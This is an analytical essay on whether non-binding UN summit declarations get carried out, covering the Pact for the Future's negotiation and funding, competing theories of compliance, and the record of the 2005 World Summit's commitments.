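# What became of earlier non-binding UN summit declarations, and what they predict for pledges on long-term risk

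## What a non-binding UN summit outcome is, and how to tell whether it was kept

A UN summit is a meeting of heads of state or government at the United Nations. It almost always ends with the states present adopting a text together, which may be called a declaration, outcome document or pact and is known generally as a summit outcome. In it, governments state what they intend to do about poverty, human rights, disease, the environment or the interests of people not yet born. A summit outcome is non-binding, which means it creates no legal duty for states, though it may carry political weight and may direct the UN's own bodies. Most are resolutions of the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. Similar texts, usually called political declarations, come out of high-level meetings, which are one-day Assembly meetings of leaders or ministers on a single subject.

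The main texts since 1997 that bear on development, global health or the long-term future are these:

- 1997: UNESCO's Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations.
- 2000: the Millennium Declaration, the source of the Millennium Development Goals for 2015.
- 2005: the World Summit Outcome, with promises on human rights, peacebuilding and protection from mass atrocities.
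- 2012: *The Future We Want*, from the Rio+20 conference on sustainable development.
- 2016, 2023 and 2024: political declarations on health, among them those on drug-resistant infections (2016 and 2024) and pandemics (2023).
- 2020: the declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, or UN75 declaration.
- 2024: the Pact for the Future.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the 1997 text at its own General Conference, which makes it the only text on the list that did not come from a summit of leaders. It is included because it is an early forerunner of the 2024 pledges on future generations.

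States adopted the Pact for the Future, the newest of these texts, on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York. It has 64 pages and 56 commitments, which it calls "actions" (International Institute for Sustainable Development, IISD, 2025). They cover sustainable development, peace and security, science and digital cooperation, youth and future generations, and the reform of global governance. Its two annexes are the Global Digital Compact, which includes AI governance, and the Declaration on Future Generations. Leaders are due to review the whole Pact in September 2028.

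### How states arrive at the text

Munoz Tellez, Danish and colleagues (2025) followed the Pact through its drafts in *Will the Pact for the Future Advance a Common Global Agenda*. They work at the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. The process began with the UN75 declaration of 2020, which asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for recommendations. He replied in 2021 with a report, *Our Common Agenda*, and in 2022 the General Assembly resolved to hold a summit and adopt a pact there. In October 2023 the Assembly's president appointed diplomats from Germany and Namibia as co-facilitators, who run the talks and draft the text.

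The co-facilitators collected hundreds of pages of suggestions, issued a "zero draft" in January 2024, and revised it in May and July as delegations reviewed the text. In late August they put the third revision under the silence procedure, under which a draft is agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. Several delegations objected to a total of 20 paragraphs. A fourth revision followed on 13 September, but disagreements continued until the morning of the summit. That morning, a group led by Russia proposed an amendment against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs. The African Group moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact by consensus.

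That sequence is consistent because consensus at the UN means only that the Assembly adopts a text without a vote. States need not agree with every paragraph, and they can join a consensus while putting their reservations on record. The Assembly adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for people who run student simulations of the Assembly.

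A companion page, the United Nations' *Action Phase*, gives the reasons governments prefer consensus. Powerful states dislike voting because their vote counts for no more than the smallest member's. Governments with doubts can go along quietly. Every government also gains leverage, because a single formal objection blocks consensus and sponsors will give up wording to avoid one. That leverage is limited because a vote remains possible, and a delegation that holds out too long may lose the vote and the concessions it had already won.

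The bargaining weakens the wording. Most of the Pact's commitments carry what Munoz Tellez and colleagues call attenuating language, which they expect to make measurable results hard to define. On taxing the very rich, for instance, states promise to "explore options for international cooperation", in "the appropriate forums". A government could keep that promise by attending a meeting. According to the guide to UN decisions, consensus is worth the bargaining because the best way to get states to act on a non-binding resolution is to have all of them agree to it. That is plausible, but the guide offers no evidence for it, and the bargaining also tends to remove commitments that would have required the most reluctant states to change.

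### What the text can and cannot command

Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost anything and make recommendations to member states (Articles 10, 13 and 14). A commission of jurists explained in the Institute of International Law's *Resolutions of the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1987) that the Charter gives the Assembly no power to enact rules that bind states in their relations with one another, and that a resolution titled "declaration" has the same legal status as any other. A resolution can still affect the law indirectly. It can serve as evidence of customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. It can also help a custom to form or set the agenda for a treaty. Adoption by consensus adds to its authority for these purposes, but none of this makes a summit promise legally binding on the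 day leaders adopt it.

The same chapter of the Charter also gives the Assembly power to make decisions that take effect. It approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members (Article 17), and it creates whatever subsidiary organs it thinks necessary (Article 22). Frowein (1989) pointed out that every international organisation has to adopt a budget and set rules for its staff, and that its law on these matters is no different from a state's internal constitutional or administrative law.

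A resolution can contain both statements of intent and instructions. "We will end hunger" is a statement of intent, which each government may act on or ignore. "We request the Secretary-General to report in two years" is an instruction that the UN's staff have to carry out. The Assembly can also set up a subsidiary body, give it members and a budget, and change it later by another resolution, all without amending the Charter or needing any parliament's ratification. It cannot make a parliament pass a law or a health ministry buy vaccines. The only thing it can require of states directly is money, because its division of the UN's costs under Article 17 binds them. The penalty for not paying is mild. Under Article 19, a state loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach two full years of contributions, and the Assembly can waive even that.

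*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) separates three features of an agreement: whether it is legally binding, how much change it demands, and whether it sets up any review of what states do. A non-binding text can be demanding and set up regular review, and a treaty need not do either. Whether treaties get better results is an empirical question.

### Who pays for a mandate

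A mandate is a task that a UN resolution gives to a UN body or official. Under rule 153 of the General Assembly's rules of procedure, the Secretary-General must estimate the cost of any draft resolution that involves spending before it is adopted. An advisory committee reports on the estimate, and then the Fifth Committee, where all member states deal with the budget, considers the proposal's effect on the UN's finances.

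If the states agree to pay jointly, the money comes from the assessed budget, which they are obliged to fund. A formula based on national income, population and debt sets each state's share. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion and the United States' share at 22 per cent. Despite this obligation, dozens of countries pay late or not at all, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN takes key step to ease financial crisis fueled by US, China* (2026).

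Voluntary contributions are a much larger source. They made up about 80 per cent of the whole UN system's funds in 2023, and about 40 per cent of the funds of the Secretariat, the UN's central staff, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025). Donors had earmarked more than 85 per cent of the system's voluntary money for specific purposes. A mandate that relies on voluntary money therefore needs a donor willing to fund it, even if the full membership agreed to it.

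Or the resolution may provide no new money. The phrase "within existing resources" means that staff must take on the new task with the people and funds they already have, so they either do less of something else or do very little of the new task. More than 15 per cent of Assembly resolutions in 2024 called for new activities on these terms, and the United Nations review found such resolutions over four times as common as in 2000.

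UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future by consensus, then approved about a third of the new money Secretary-General Guterres requested to begin carrying it out. He asked for $8.5 million for 2025, and the Fifth Committee approved $2.9 million, IISD reported.

The UN is short of cash because states have not paid their dues. They owed more than $6.5 billion in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reported that the UN's controller had warned that the regular budget would run out of cash by the end of August without new payments. Guterres launched UN80, a cost-cutting and reform programme, in March 2025. By October 2026 the Secretariat had given up 3,116 regular-budget posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

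Even a mandate with a line in the assessed budget may therefore be underfunded. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) argues that mandates keep expanding while funding shifts towards money that donors control, and that this is a deeper problem than the immediate crisis.

Mandates also rarely come with an end date or a review clause, which fixes when states will examine how a commitment has fared. More than 85 per cent of active mandates have no instructions on review or termination, according to the 2025 mandate review. The Assembly has since promised to do better, in a resolution that Global Issues' *UN80* (2026) reported in early April 2026. States commit in it to writing clearer mandates with review clauses, timelines and, "as appropriate", expected funding arrangements, according to the text reprinted in *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation,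 Implementation and Review* (Dodds, 2026). This promise is easy to check, because if states keep it, the share of new mandates without a review clause should fall well below 85 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

### Four tests of follow-through

Whether states "kept" a summit commitment can mean several things, and two people can disagree about a declaration while agreeing on all the facts. It helps to ask four questions separately:

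1. Did the UN or its members take the promised formal step, such as passing a resolution, creating a body or publishing a report?
2. Does the resulting body or process work? That is, does it meet, have staff and money, and do the job it exists for?
3. Did states change what they do, in their laws, budgets or programmes?
4. Did the outcome in the world change?

The Assembly can often meet the first test by itself, and it has a good deal of control over the second. The third is up to governments, and the fourth depends on governments as well as on harvests, wars, prices and inventions. The evidence also gets harder to find from the first test to the fourth. A search of UN documents usually settles the first, while the fourth may need years of statistics that poor countries do not collect. The first test does not apply to some commitments, because a declaration of principle may promise no formal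 step.

In an invented example, leaders at a summit promise to halve annual deaths from river floods in ten years, from 6,000 to 3,000, and to set up a UN forum on flood warning. The Assembly creates the forum the following spring, within existing resources, so the pledge passes the first test. The forum has two staff on loan from another office and meets for two days a year. It publishes guidance that some national weather services use, which is a weak pass on the second test. Over the decade, 20 of the 60 most flood-prone countries build warning systems. In the tenth year floods kill 6,200 people, so the pledge fails the fourth test outright. A UN official who wrote that the Assembly had set up the forum on time and as promised would be telling the truth, and so would a journalist who wrote that the pledge had failed.

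### Why a missed target is not proof of failure

Neither statement shows whether the pledge did any good, because that depends on what would have happened without the declaration (the counterfactual). Suppose that more people were moving onto flood plains every year, and that without the new warning systems floods would have killed 8,000 people in the tenth year. Then the systems saved 1,800 lives that year (8,000 minus 6,200), even though deaths were 3,200 above the target. Negotiators chose that target, and if they had chosen 7,000 instead, the same 6,200 deaths would have met it.

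The declaration may deserve credit for only some of the warning systems. If 15 of the 20 countries had set money aside for theirs before the summit, the declaration can account for five at most. States could also have met the target for deaths without any help from the declaration, if deaths fell to 3,000 because of dams that governments had planned decades earlier.

Critics of the Pact have cited missed targets. Peter Singer, a former adviser to the head of the World Health Organization (not the philosopher), noted that only 17 per cent of the targets under the Sustainable Development Goals, which states adopted in 2015 for 2030, were on track. In Health Policy Watch's *Can ‘Pact for the Future’ Really Help Reinvigorate UN’s Sustainable Development Pathway?*, Singer asked why anyone should expect the UN to achieve its next list after failing at the last. This is reasonable as a forecast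 about whether states will hit the next set of targets, but it doesn't show that the goals changed nothing, because the 17 per cent figure doesn't measure where the world would have been without them. Defenders usually reply that things would have been worse, a claim that needs evidence just as much.

That evidence is hard to get, partly because when every state adopts a text by consensus, there are no non-signers to compare the signers with. Researchers can instead check whether the trend changed after the declaration, compare problems that received a target with similar problems that did not, or trace a law or budget through the papers of the ministry that proposed it. Each method can mislead. The trend may have started changing before the declaration, negotiators may prefer targets on which progress is already under way, and officials often cite a UN text to support something they already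 meant to do.

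## Four views of what such declarations achieve

People who agree on what happened after a declaration still disagree about how much of it the declaration caused. Most hold one or a mixture of four views: that declarations start norms and institutions that grow later (the growth view); that they mostly change how governments talk (the talk view); that whether a text is carried out depends on how well it is designed (the design view); or that power and money determine what happens, and the text adds little (the power view).

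An invented pledge makes the four views easier to compare. Suppose leaders at a 2030 summit promise to store enough food to feed their populations if a volcanic eruption ruins two years of harvests. Eruptions of that size are rare, the food costs money now, and nobody will punish a government that ignores the promise.

### The growth view

Advocates of the Declaration on Future Generations point to two precedents. *A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations* (Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva, 2024) credits the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights with spurring systems to protect human rights around the world, and the UN's 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment with the spread of national environment ministries. The Strategist's *UN looks to rectify the past in its Pact for the Future* suggests that people may eventually see the new declaration as they see the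 1948 one.

Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* that a declaration gives officials, campaigners and judges a text to cite. In their account, as more people and institutions accept its principles, governments increasingly act on them, a self-reinforcing process that the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink named a "norm cascade". The brief calls declarations "not panaceas" and accepts that governments still violate human rights norms that nearly everyone endorses. Both briefs also ask for a UN envoy and a forum to maintain attention to the subject, so their case is stronger for a declaration that comes with institutions than for one that stands alone.

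The best evidence for the growth view comes from the spread of environment ministries. In *The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century*, Frank, Hironaka and Schofer used event-history analysis, which tests what makes a country take a step sooner or later. They studied national parks, chapters of international environmental associations, memberships in intergovernmental environmental bodies, environmental impact assessment laws, and environment ministries. For all five, the worldwide spread of the idea that states are responsible for the environment explained more than a country's own pollution or wealth did. The effect was especially strong in countries with dense ties to the rest of the world. In *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) studied the years from 1960 to 2009 and found a narrower effect, that countries had strong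 incentives to found a ministry if they were becoming democracies while the environment was prominent internationally.

Neither finding isolates the effect of the Stockholm conference, and some governments acted before it met, which makes it hard to give the conference the main credit. According to Kaiser and Meyer, in *International Organizations and Environmental Protection in the Global Twentieth Century*, the first wave of ministries ran from 1970 to 1973 and included Australia, Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Sweden had founded its environmental protection agency in 1967, and the United States followed in 1970. The UN began planning the conference in 1968, so the preparations may have prompted some governments to act early. The same public alarm about pollution may also have produced both the conference and the ministries.

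The early examples cited for the Declaration on Future Generations have a similar problem. The Strategist cites the commissioner for future generations that Wales created in 2015, nine years before the declaration. School of International Futures' *One Year in Practice*, a review by advocates, highlights Jamaica's use of the Sustainable Development Goals in its national development plan, but states also adopted those goals in 2015. These cases show that governments can plan for the long term, but not that a UN declaration makes them do it.

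The 1948 and 1972 precedents are also a biased sample, because advocates chose them knowing how well they had turned out. A fairer test would take all the declarations of principle from some period and count how many led to anything.

On the growth view, the food pledge might not have increased food reserves by 2035, but by the 2050s there should be laws, court rulings and agencies that trace back to it. Defenders of the view can always answer a disappointing result by asking for more time, so it needs a deadline. The Assembly took 18 years to turn much of the Universal Declaration into two binding treaties, so 25 years is a reasonable allowance. If researchers found no such laws, rulings or agencies by then, or found that the countries with reserves had all started building them before 2030, that would count heavily against the view.

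### The talk view

A commentary in Daily Sabah (2024) argues that summits have turned making commitments into a ritual. The Pact for the Future reaffirms nuclear disarmament while the United States, Russia and China modernise their arsenals. Every major summit promises young people a part in global governance, yet they still have little say. The Strategist, though hopeful about the Pact, concedes that the document largely repeats abstract language that states had already agreed.

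The Assembly's practice gives this view some support. *The Mandate Trap* (Global Observatory, 2025) reports that over 30 per cent of the topics on the Assembly's 1990 agenda were still there in 2024, and many resolutions return each year with minimal changes. A topic may stay on the agenda because the problem persists, but it is harder to justify adopting nearly the same text each time.

The best argument for the talk view is that governments can change what they say more easily than what they spend. Adding a paragraph to a speech costs nothing, but moving money in a budget means taking it from someone who will object. If a pledge creates some pressure to respond and no penalty for responding badly, most governments will choose the easiest response. Scholars of the Sustainable Development Goals have so far found mainly changes in debate, rather than changes in laws and policies or new departments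 or programmes.

A defender of the growth view can accept all of this and reply that talk comes before action. Whether action follows is partly an open question even for the environment, where the growth view has its best evidence. Kaiser and Meyer leave to future research the question of how far the new environmental rhetoric changed national and local policy. A country could have an environment ministry and still do little. They also note that after the 1973 oil crisis governments worried more about unemployment and deficits, and were sometimes less willing to pay for environmental protection.

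If this view is right, we should expect ministers to mention food reserves in their speeches after the pledge and national strategies to gain a section on volcanoes, while the amount of food in storage stays on its earlier trend. One budget line that officials can trace to the pledge would be a minor exception, but a few dozen across different kinds of countries would refute the view.

### The design view

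Many campaigners and people who work at the UN think declarations fail because of how states write their commitments. In their view, whether states carry out a text depends on whether it has a named owner, money, measurable targets and a review date. SAIIA's *The Pact for the Future*, a commentary from the South African Institute of International Affairs, objects that the Pact has no comprehensive measures to ensure states follow through. Collen Vixen Kelapile, an ambassador who was chief of staff to the Assembly's president until days before the summit, warned in Diplomatic Courier in January 2026 that the Pact could join a "long list of unfulfilled multilateral promises". He proposed that governments build its goals into their policies and budgets.

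Similar complaints followed the 2018 declaration on non-communicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes. *Competing Frames in Global Health Governance* compared what governments and organisations had asked for with what the declaration contained. Twenty-two statements called for more money and 18 for better monitoring, but the declaration made no concrete commitment on either. The International Diabetes Federation said it was "gravely concerned" about the lack of monitoring.

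Rodi, Obermeyer and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison in *Political rationale, aims, and outcomes of health-related high-level meetings and special sessions*. They studied five Assembly meetings: HIV/AIDS in 2001, non-communicable diseases in 2011, drug-resistant infections in 2016, tuberculosis in 2018 and universal health coverage in 2019. The HIV declaration had many specific targets with deadlines. International aid for HIV then grew from nearly $1.6 billion in 2001 to nearly $12 billion in 2011, and deaths fell. The declaration on drug-resistant infections had no such targets, and the researchers judged that it had a limited effect on the problem. They recommend that every future declaration include specific, measurable targets with dates.

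Their own cases make that conclusion shaky. The tuberculosis declaration had four such targets, yet cases and deaths kept falling during the period they could observe at about the same pace as before. The HIV meeting was also the only one with the Secretary-General's personal commitment and the Security Council's involvement, and a large activist movement was pressing governments to act. With five meetings and one clear success, nobody can tell which of these factors mattered, or whether the targets did. Rodi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may only reflect favourable conditions that existed before the meetings.

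The UN's current reforms rest on the design view. "Effective reviews are the exception, not the rule," Guterres told the Assembly in August 2025, according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025). His proposals include expiry clauses in new resolutions and more collective reviews of old ones, according to IISD's *UN80 Initiative Launches Report Reviewing Implementation of Mandates* (2025). On 31 March 2026, the Assembly adopted a resolution on clearer mandates by 168 votes to 4, Global Issues reported. But an earlier review had found the same faults, and the United Nations' *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) acknowledges that the effort failed and that the problems have intensified over the last twenty years. States had plenty of time to correct vague, unfunded mandates if these were an oversight, so perhaps many states prefer them that way.

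A believer in design would expect reserves to grow if the food pledge gives the job to a particular UN agency, sets a tonnage, specifies who pays and fixes a year for review, and not to grow otherwise. It would count against this view if well-designed commitments failed about as often as vague ones, or if they succeeded only in countries that were already acting.

### The power view

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make the classic argument that states mostly sign up to what they would nearly have done anyway, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were answering what they called the managerial school, whose members had found that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading members, put most failures to comply down to unclear texts, states' lack of capacity, and social or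 economic changes beyond anyone's control. Their remedies, such as technical and financial help and more openness about what each state does, resemble those of the design view.

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it meant. In their analogy, a school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with far fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose what their treaties require. To know whether a treaty achieved anything, one has to know its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

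A model of two states, each starting with tariffs of 100 per cent, supports this argument. Each state values the next period's gains at 95 per cent of the present one's. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by cheating. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. A 5 per cent cut requires a threat of two periods of retaliation, and even a threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

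The argument concerns treaties on things like tariffs and arms, and needs adjusting to fit summit declarations. States face no formal punishment for breaking a summit promise, so by this logic they will keep only the promises that demand almost nothing of them. Treaty negotiators also avoid terms they expect governments to break, since such a treaty would waste their effort. Summit negotiators have less reason for caution and can set ambitious numerical targets because nobody will enforce them. The power view therefore predicts that states will keep easy promises and miss grand ones. HIV partly fits this, because Rodi and colleagues found that no country reached all the targets in the declarations. The huge increase in funding fits less well, unless donors would have paid it anyway. Rodi and colleagues conclude that the will of individual leaders, backed by momentum in society, ultimately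 makes the difference.

The power view can also account for the evidence in favor of good design. Governments that already intend to act have no reason to resist targets, funding and reviews, while those that don't will bargain for vague wording. Good design would then be correlated with success without causing it.

The power view has a weakness too, because when a state acts after a pledge, a sceptic can always say it was willing all along. Researchers therefore have to measure willingness before the pledge, from budgets, laws and existing plans. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the state's position at signing or its trend up to then as the baseline. For the food pledge, the power view predicts that countries already building reserves in 2029 will continue and that the others will not start, regardless of the pledge's wording. Costly new reserves in many countries that had no such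 plans would be strong evidence against it.

### Where the views part

Some facts that people cite in this debate fit all four views, so they settle nothing. These six questions do more to separate them:

1. Do promised bodies get founded? All four views allow for a cheap body with few powers. The power view would have trouble explaining a body that costs strong states something they value.
2. Do these bodies do the work they were founded for? The design view expects them to if they have a clear task and enough money. The power view expects the work to stop where it troubles an important member, and the talk view expects mostly meetings and reports.
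3. Do numerical goals change outcomes? The design view expects them to when someone owns the goal and pays for it. The power view expects trends to carry on much as before.
4. Do principles without an owner matter later? This divides the growth view from the design view most sharply. UNESCO's declaration of 1997 has had almost 30 years in which to matter.
5. Does design cause follow-through or only accompany it? An answer requires comparing commitments that states were about equally willing to carry out but wrote differently.
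6. Do the precedents carry over to rare, long-term risks? The 2023 brief by Hale and colleagues notes that the United States spent less than $10 billion a year on preventing pandemics before COVID-19, whose lasting cost some projections put above $50 trillion. The chance of a pandemic within a single political cycle had seemed low enough to ignore. For the brief's authors this is a reason to have a declaration. It is also a reason to expect governments to neglect one, because people with HIV could march and vote in 2001, and the victims of a disaster that has not happened yet cannot.

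## The promises of the 2005 World Summit: which were kept

The 2005 World Summit is a good first test of the four views because its outcome contains nearly every kind of commitment, and states have had more than twenty years to act on them. About 170 leaders met in New York from 14 to 16 September 2005 and adopted the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) without a vote. Some of its 178 paragraphs are instructions the Assembly could carry out itself. Others depend on governments to spend money or ratify treaties, and many only welcome what others were already doing.

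The verb used in a pledge is a poor predictor of whether it was kept. Leaders "resolve to create" a Human Rights Council, and the General Assembly founded it six months later. They also "resolve to delete" the UN Charter's references to enemy states, but those references remain.

### What the Assembly did quickly, and what it didn't

The Assembly and the Security Council jointly founded the Peacebuilding Commission on 20 December 2005. It was due to start work by 31 December but first met in June 2006. The Human Rights Council followed in March 2006, although the United States voted against it.

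Member states also kept several less famous promises. In December 2005 the Assembly adopted a protocol extending legal protection for UN personnel, within the year leaders had allowed. It adopted a counter-terrorism strategy in September 2006, a convention on the rights of people with disabilities that December, and a declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples in 2007. Leaders had also promised to double the regular budget of the UN's human rights office within five years, and it had roughly doubled by 2010–11.

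One of the best-kept promises, to make humanitarian money faster and more predictable, was also among the most vaguely worded. Leaders agreed to do this "in part by improving" the Central Emergency Revolving Fund, but named no sum, date or responsible official. At the time the fund could only lend money, up to $50 million, to UN agencies waiting for donors' money. In December 2005 the General Assembly renamed it the Central Emergency Response Fund and added grants, with a target of $450 million. It opened in March 2006 and has made grants ever since, often within days of a disaster.

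The creation of the Central Emergency Response Fund is hard to explain on the design view. It is easier to explain on the power view, because Britain had been campaigning for such a fund since 2004 and several donors were ready to pay. Donors have since fallen short of the $1 billion yearly target that the General Assembly endorsed in 2016. The fund's faster grants have probably saved lives, but it is hard to say how many, since donors might have given some of the same money later by other routes.

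The UN set up the Democracy Fund, which gives small grants to civil society groups, two months before the summit. At the summit, leaders only welcomed the fund and invited "interested" states to consider contributing, so it shouldn't count as a promise kept, although it often appears among the summit's achievements.

The Assembly also failed to do two things that were in its power. Leaders stressed the need to conclude a comprehensive convention on terrorism by September 2006, but states still disagree about whom it should cover, particularly whether it should apply to states' armed forces and to people fighting a foreign occupation. Leaders also promised to review all UN mandates older than five years and to make the resulting decisions during 2006. That review failed, and the UN is now reviewing its mandates again.

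### The responsibility to protect

In paragraphs 138 and 139, the best-known part of the outcome document, leaders accept that each state has a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states should help, first by peaceful means. If those means are inadequate and a government is "manifestly failing" to protect its people, states are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis". The Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) kept their vetoes, and no state took on a new duty to use force in any particular case.

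The summit's formal steps on the responsibility to protect were modest. The General Assembly would continue to consider the principle, and states would support an early-warning capability at the UN. Both happened. The UN has an office and a special adviser for this purpose, and the Assembly held its 17th meeting on the subject in July 2026, according to the *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, which campaigns for the principle.

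The most forceful use of the principle came in Libya in 2011. As Muammar Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. An air campaign, soon under NATO command, ran from March to October and ended after rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi. Supporters credit it with preventing a massacre in Benghazi. Critics, including Russia and China, objected that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one to change the government, and Libya later fell into civil war. In November 2011 Brazil proposed a "responsibility while protecting", under which the Council would supervise such operations more closely.

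Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria in October 2011, and more vetoes followed. Russian diplomats cited Libya as a reason. But Russia was also allied with the Syrian government, so the Council might well have deadlocked over Syria even without the Libyan campaign.

Global Issues' *A Growing Gap between Principle and Implementation* (2025) cites a report by Secretary-General Guterres that names Kenya and The Gambia as successes for the principle. In Kenya, mediators led by former Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a power-sharing deal after the election violence of 2007–08. In The Gambia, West African governments sent troops in January 2017, and a president who had lost an election left the country. Both are real achievements, but it is not clear how much the 2005 pledge contributed to them. West African states had already sent troops into Liberia and Sierra Leone in the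 1990s.

More than a dozen states have created national bodies to prevent atrocities since 2005, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General’s 2025 Report on R2P* (2025). The same summary reports that atrocity crimes have increased, and that the number of forcibly displaced people rose from 37 million in 2005 to 123 million by October 2024. Displacement is a crude measure, because people also flee wars in which neither side commits atrocities, but nothing in these figures suggests that the promise reversed the trend. Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025) reported that Guterres called the commitment "an unfulfilled promise".

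In the July 2026 debate, nearly all speakers reaffirmed the two paragraphs. Twenty speakers, on behalf of 68 states, raised Gaza and the rest of the Occupied Palestinian Territory when discussing double standards. Most of those who discussed the Security Council criticised its failure to act in time. According to Global Issues, 121 states had by 2022 signed a code that asks Council members not to vote against credible resolutions to stop mass atrocities. France and the United Kingdom are the only permanent members to have signed it.

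The growth view is supported by the offices, the national bodies and a vocabulary that governments of all kinds now use. But collective action by the Security Council, which is the decisive step, still depends on the permanent members' interests in each case, as the power view would predict.

### The aid target

The aid pledge committed countries to less than its reputation suggests. The target of 0.7 per cent of national income was already 35 years old in 2005, and the European Union had agreed its own timetable for reaching it four months before the summit. In paragraph 23, leaders "welcome" the extra money that would follow from timetables "by many developed countries" to reach 0.5 per cent by 2010 and 0.7 per cent by 2015, and urge the remaining rich countries to make "concrete efforts". The United States, which has never accepted the target, could join a consensus on those terms.

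Donors missed their aid targets for both 2010 and 2015. Aid was about a third of one per cent of their combined income in 2005, about the same in 2010, and 0.30 per cent in 2015. It grew in absolute terms, but in 2010 it was about $19 billion less than donors had led the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles the figures, to expect.

Aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, to $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of donors' income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Meeting the 0.7 per cent target would have taken about $470 billion. The United States accounted for three quarters of the decline. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the target, and all four had already done so in 2005. The OECD projects a further fall of 5.8 per cent in 2026. The OECD has changed how it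 counts loans since 2005, but the change raised the 2025 total by only 1.6 per cent.

The United Kingdom is the best example of the target working. It reached 0.7 per cent in 2013 and wrote the figure into law in 2015, and campaigners could hold ministers to an internationally recognised number. The government still cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021. The target had dates and good annual statistics, and so most of the features that matter on the design view, but it had no way to make a finance ministry pay.

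### The promises to amend the Charter

Leaders also said they should delete the Charter's chapter on the Trusteeship Council, which oversaw certain territories on their way to self-government and has had none to oversee since 1994. They resolved to remove the "enemy state" references, which exempt some measures against the losing side in the Second World War from the Charter's usual limits. They called for "early reform" of the Security Council to make it more representative, and asked the General Assembly to review progress by the end of 2005.

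None of the three has happened. Under Article 108 of the Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any permanent member can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it.

The enemy state clauses are the most instructive case, because no country would have lost anything by deleting them. The Assembly had recognised them as obsolete in 1995 with no votes against, and China and Russia joined the 2005 consensus to delete them. Nobody followed up, perhaps because governments did not want to open the Charter to amendment for a minor change while Security Council reform was unsettled.

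Two decades later the clauses are in dispute again. In November 2025 the Chinese embassy in Tokyo suggested that the UN's founding members keep a right to act against renewed Japanese aggression, according to Kyodo News' *China’s UN enemy-clause claim ‘unacceptable’*. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki* (2026), Japan's ambassador to the UN answered a Russian statement by citing the resolutions of 1995 and 2005. In August 2026 a Chinese spokesperson endorsed remarks in which Russia's foreign minister had pointed Japan to the clauses, and stressed their "binding force", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026* (2026). Japan can cite the 2005 promise, but the clauses remain in the Charter and a permanent member now has a reason to keep them.

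Talks on reforming the Security Council have at least continued. The Assembly agreed in 2008 to open intergovernmental negotiations and has renewed them at every session since, according to the United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council*. When it did so again in July 2026, India's representative counted 17 cycles with "no liberation in sight", according to the United Nations' *Adopting Several Drafts, General Assembly Decides to Immediately Continue Negotiations*. Japan, Brazil, Germany and India asked for a single consolidated model and talks based on a written text. Pakistan's representative objected that states must first converge on the substance. In October China's ambassador opposed moving hastily to such a text or setting "artificial timelines", according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026).

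AlBanai (2026), the Kuwaiti ambassador who co-chairs the talks, is more hopeful in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation*, seeing more structured and concrete approaches in recent years. The African Union did submit a detailed model in 2026. Enlargement also has a precedent from 1963, when the Assembly voted to expand the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, but all four ratified the change within two years. Even so, after 18 years of talks, states have no common text to negotiate from. The Assembly is quite unlikely to have adopted an amendment on the Council's membership by the Pact for the Future's review in September 2028.

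### The subject that leaders left out

Apart from support for a treaty against nuclear terrorism, the outcome document has no commitments on nuclear weapons. Its arms-control paragraphs deal with small arms and landmines. Earlier drafts had a section on disarmament and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but states could not agree which of the two to stress, and negotiators dropped the section. A conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty had broken down in May over similar disputes. Annan, then Secretary-General, called the omission a disgrace.

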